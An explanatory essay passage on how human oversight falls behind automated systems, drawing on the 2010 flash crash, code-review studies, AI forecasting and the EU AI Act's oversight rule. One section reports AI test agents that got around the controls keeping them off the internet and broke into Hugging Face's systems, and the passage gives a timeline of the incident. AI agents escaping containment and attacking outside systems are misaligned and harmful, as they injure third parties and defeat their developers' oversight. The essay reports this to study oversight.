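The program had almost no foresight. Its target was to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 20,000 contracts were traded in a minute, it would sell 1,800. If fast traders then passed contracts among themselves and raised the total to 60,000, it would sell 5,400, although no new long-term buyers had arrived.

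The pause didn't require anyone to understand this. Five seconds is too short for most people to do anything useful, so the pause probably worked mainly by interrupting the programs' reactions to each other. We can't prove from one event that the pause caused the recovery, but the timing is consistent with it. The selling program also kept running for another five minutes without pushing prices back down.

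The pause covered only one market, and a second collapse, in individual shares, began at about the same time. Benzinga's *SEC Report* quotes the regulators' finding that the circuit breakers meant to halt the whole market never activated. FOW reports that more than 20,000 trades were later cancelled. Exchanges could do this because they record every trade and have rules for undoing obvious mistakes.

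### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. AI agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report gives the following dates.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents start getting around the controls that kept them off the internet |
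| 11 to 13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents and starts to contain them |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the recovered record contains about 17,600 agent actions over roughly four and a half days. A reviewer checking 40 a day would need 440 days to read them all, though she could see that something was wrong without doing so. The agents' speed also matters less here than speed did in the 2010 crash, because three days passed between the first internet access and the break-in. That was long enough for a person to stop the test if anyone had understood what was happening.

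Hugging Face's security staff, helped by their own AI agents, had already detected and stopped the activity on their systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled. OpenAI had an off switch but, like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, didn't know it needed to use it. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

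The attack is weak evidence of superior foresight. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) attributed it to models "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test, and such a focus doesn't require a long-range plan against the company. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards for the test, and says those on its released products would have flagged the activity.

Explaining the attack took much longer than carrying it out. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes an independent analysis by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The analysis ran to 91 pages, covered only 7 to 13 July, and came out on 26 August.

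### When output doubles

Review can also fall behind during ordinary work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling each engineer's output within a year by using AI. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before the company adopts them.

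Output reached 2.09 times its early-2025 level in April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement. The company's total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The table applies the study's percentages to every 100 changes in early 2025 and the corresponding 310 in April 2026.

| What people did with the changes | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
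|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. AI tools took over much of the checking, and the share of changes they covered rose from about 19% to about 84%.

This may have done the company little harm. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But their measures miss service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain, and such problems may take years to appear. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so the researchers consider its gain in output an upper bound for other firms.

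*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public software projects from 224 organisations and found that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The typical rate was about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed them. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30%. Their rate was already low before then, so AI can't fully explain why their changes are reviewed less often.

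*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects closed most changes people made with AI without explicitly reviewing them. Among people using AI, contributors with little responsibility for the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members, but the pattern was reversed for work done without AI. Maintainers may have been giving these contributors easier tasks, and the study recommends investigating which tasks each group receives.

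### Why people hand decisions over

People can lose control of decisions even when they have time to review them, because they may stop checking an AI's advice if it is usually right. Suppose an AI is right about 98% of code changes and a person needs 15 minutes to check each one. On average, she finds one mistake in every 50 checks, which takes 12.5 hours. If the AI improves to 99.8%, finding one takes 125 hours. Checking then looks like a waste of time, even though a single mistake can do as much harm as before.

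Competition adds pressure to skip checks. In the queue example, a firm that checks every action completes 40 a day, while a rival that checks none completes 100. He and colleagues mention that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. Astral Codex Ten expects businesses to ask AI forecasters how much a new product will earn, partly because their investors will ask too. A manager who goes against such a forecast and fails will have to justify that decision.

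An AI's reasons can also take far longer to check than to produce. The forecast about halving the rate of colds took five minutes and cited 212 sources. Reading them at five minutes each would take almost 18 hours. *Telling the Future* argues that a probability alone is of little use to decision-makers, who need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change its chances.

Someone who can't check the reasons for a forecast may simply accept or reject it. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI, enforced by technical checks on data centres. They gave it 1% and 2.2%. His movement was putting its money and energy into such a treaty, and he stayed hopeful because he thought AI forecasters were probably unreliable about such unusual events. He had some grounds for this, since AI experts have sometimes predicted AI progress better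 than superforecasters. But anyone who dislikes a forecast can call the question unusual, and Alexander admits his reaction was "a bad look".

### AI forecasters as advisers

The same speed can help people decide. Alexander says consulting human superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so institutions do it for only a few important questions. Suppose a ministry wants to know how each of 12 versions of a tax policy would affect 5 outcomes. If each of the 60 conditional forecasts cost $8 and took five minutes, as the forecast about colds did, the full set would cost $480 and take five hours. The ministry could then drop the worst options before committing to one.

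As with the question about elections and the economy, these forecasts help only if they isolate the effect of the choice. Alexander points out that prediction markets struggle to do this because they have to settle bets by what actually happens. The ministry can ask an AI directly for the effect of each policy, and FutureSearch added an option for such questions after seeing a draft of Alexander's article. The answers may still be wrong, and nobody will be able to check the ones about policies the ministry rejects.

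AI forecasts could also help with the queue of actions awaiting review. If a reviewer picks 40 of the day's 100 actions at random, she will on average see 40% of the harmful ones. If an AI ranks the actions by likely harm and she reviews the top 40, she will see 90% of the harmful ones if the AI has placed that many there. She may still approve some of them, because people who are worse than an AI at a task often misjudge when to overrule it. The ranking will also fail where the ranking AI has the same blind spots as the acting system, as a second copy of KataGo would if it checked the first.

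### Halts and limits on irreversible actions

US regulators responded to the 2010 crash with a longer automatic halt. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a rule that stops trading in a share for five minutes on every US exchange if its price moves 10% within five minutes. An advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

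A halt can cause harm if it covers only part of a system. On the day of the crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' early hypothesis that this made matters worse. Halts also slow work down. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity", and a company may be tempted to relax such controls if its rivals don't adopt them.

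Limits on irreversible actions interrupt less work. If only 30 of the 100 daily actions are hard to undo, a reviewer can approve those in advance and let the rest proceed. People must still notice any harm from the other 70 while they can undo it. OpenAI traced the attack 12 days after the agents first gained internet access, and no one can reliably take back information that leaks during such a delay.

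Somebody also has to decide which actions are reversible, and that means forecasting what would happen if each were taken. A day's output at the bottle factory looks easy to correct, but six months of it bankrupts the owner. A limit on the total, such as the number of unsold bottles, would catch a problem that a daily check would miss.

### Earning permission in stages

An owner can also give a system more freedom as its record improves, but a good record is weak evidence about rare failures. If 1% of a system's actions cause harm, the chance of no harm in 300 independent actions is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean record of 300 actions is therefore good evidence only that the rate is below about 1%. At 100 actions a day, the system could still cause harm about once a day.

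Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 actions are harmful requires checking about 30,000 actions and finding no harm. A reviewer who checks 40 a day would need 750 days, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the system. The result also applies only to conditions like those in which the actions were taken, and it is useful only if any harm is visible when the reviewer checks the action.

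He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. This makes the loss of review deliberate, but it doesn't give reviewers more time.

### A legal duty of oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

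The duty doesn't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments now in force moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. If an employer gave one recruiter a stop button and 10,000 applications screened by AI, it is unclear whether that would count as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that regulators will find it hard to define effective oversight and test for it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* adds that people may judge an AI's decisions badly because they can't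 always tell how it reached them.

The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities on the grounds that the requirement is disproportionate. Action therefore has to wait for human review, and the second check halves the number of matches reviewers can handle. Two reviewers who could each check 40 matches a day can clear only 40 between them.
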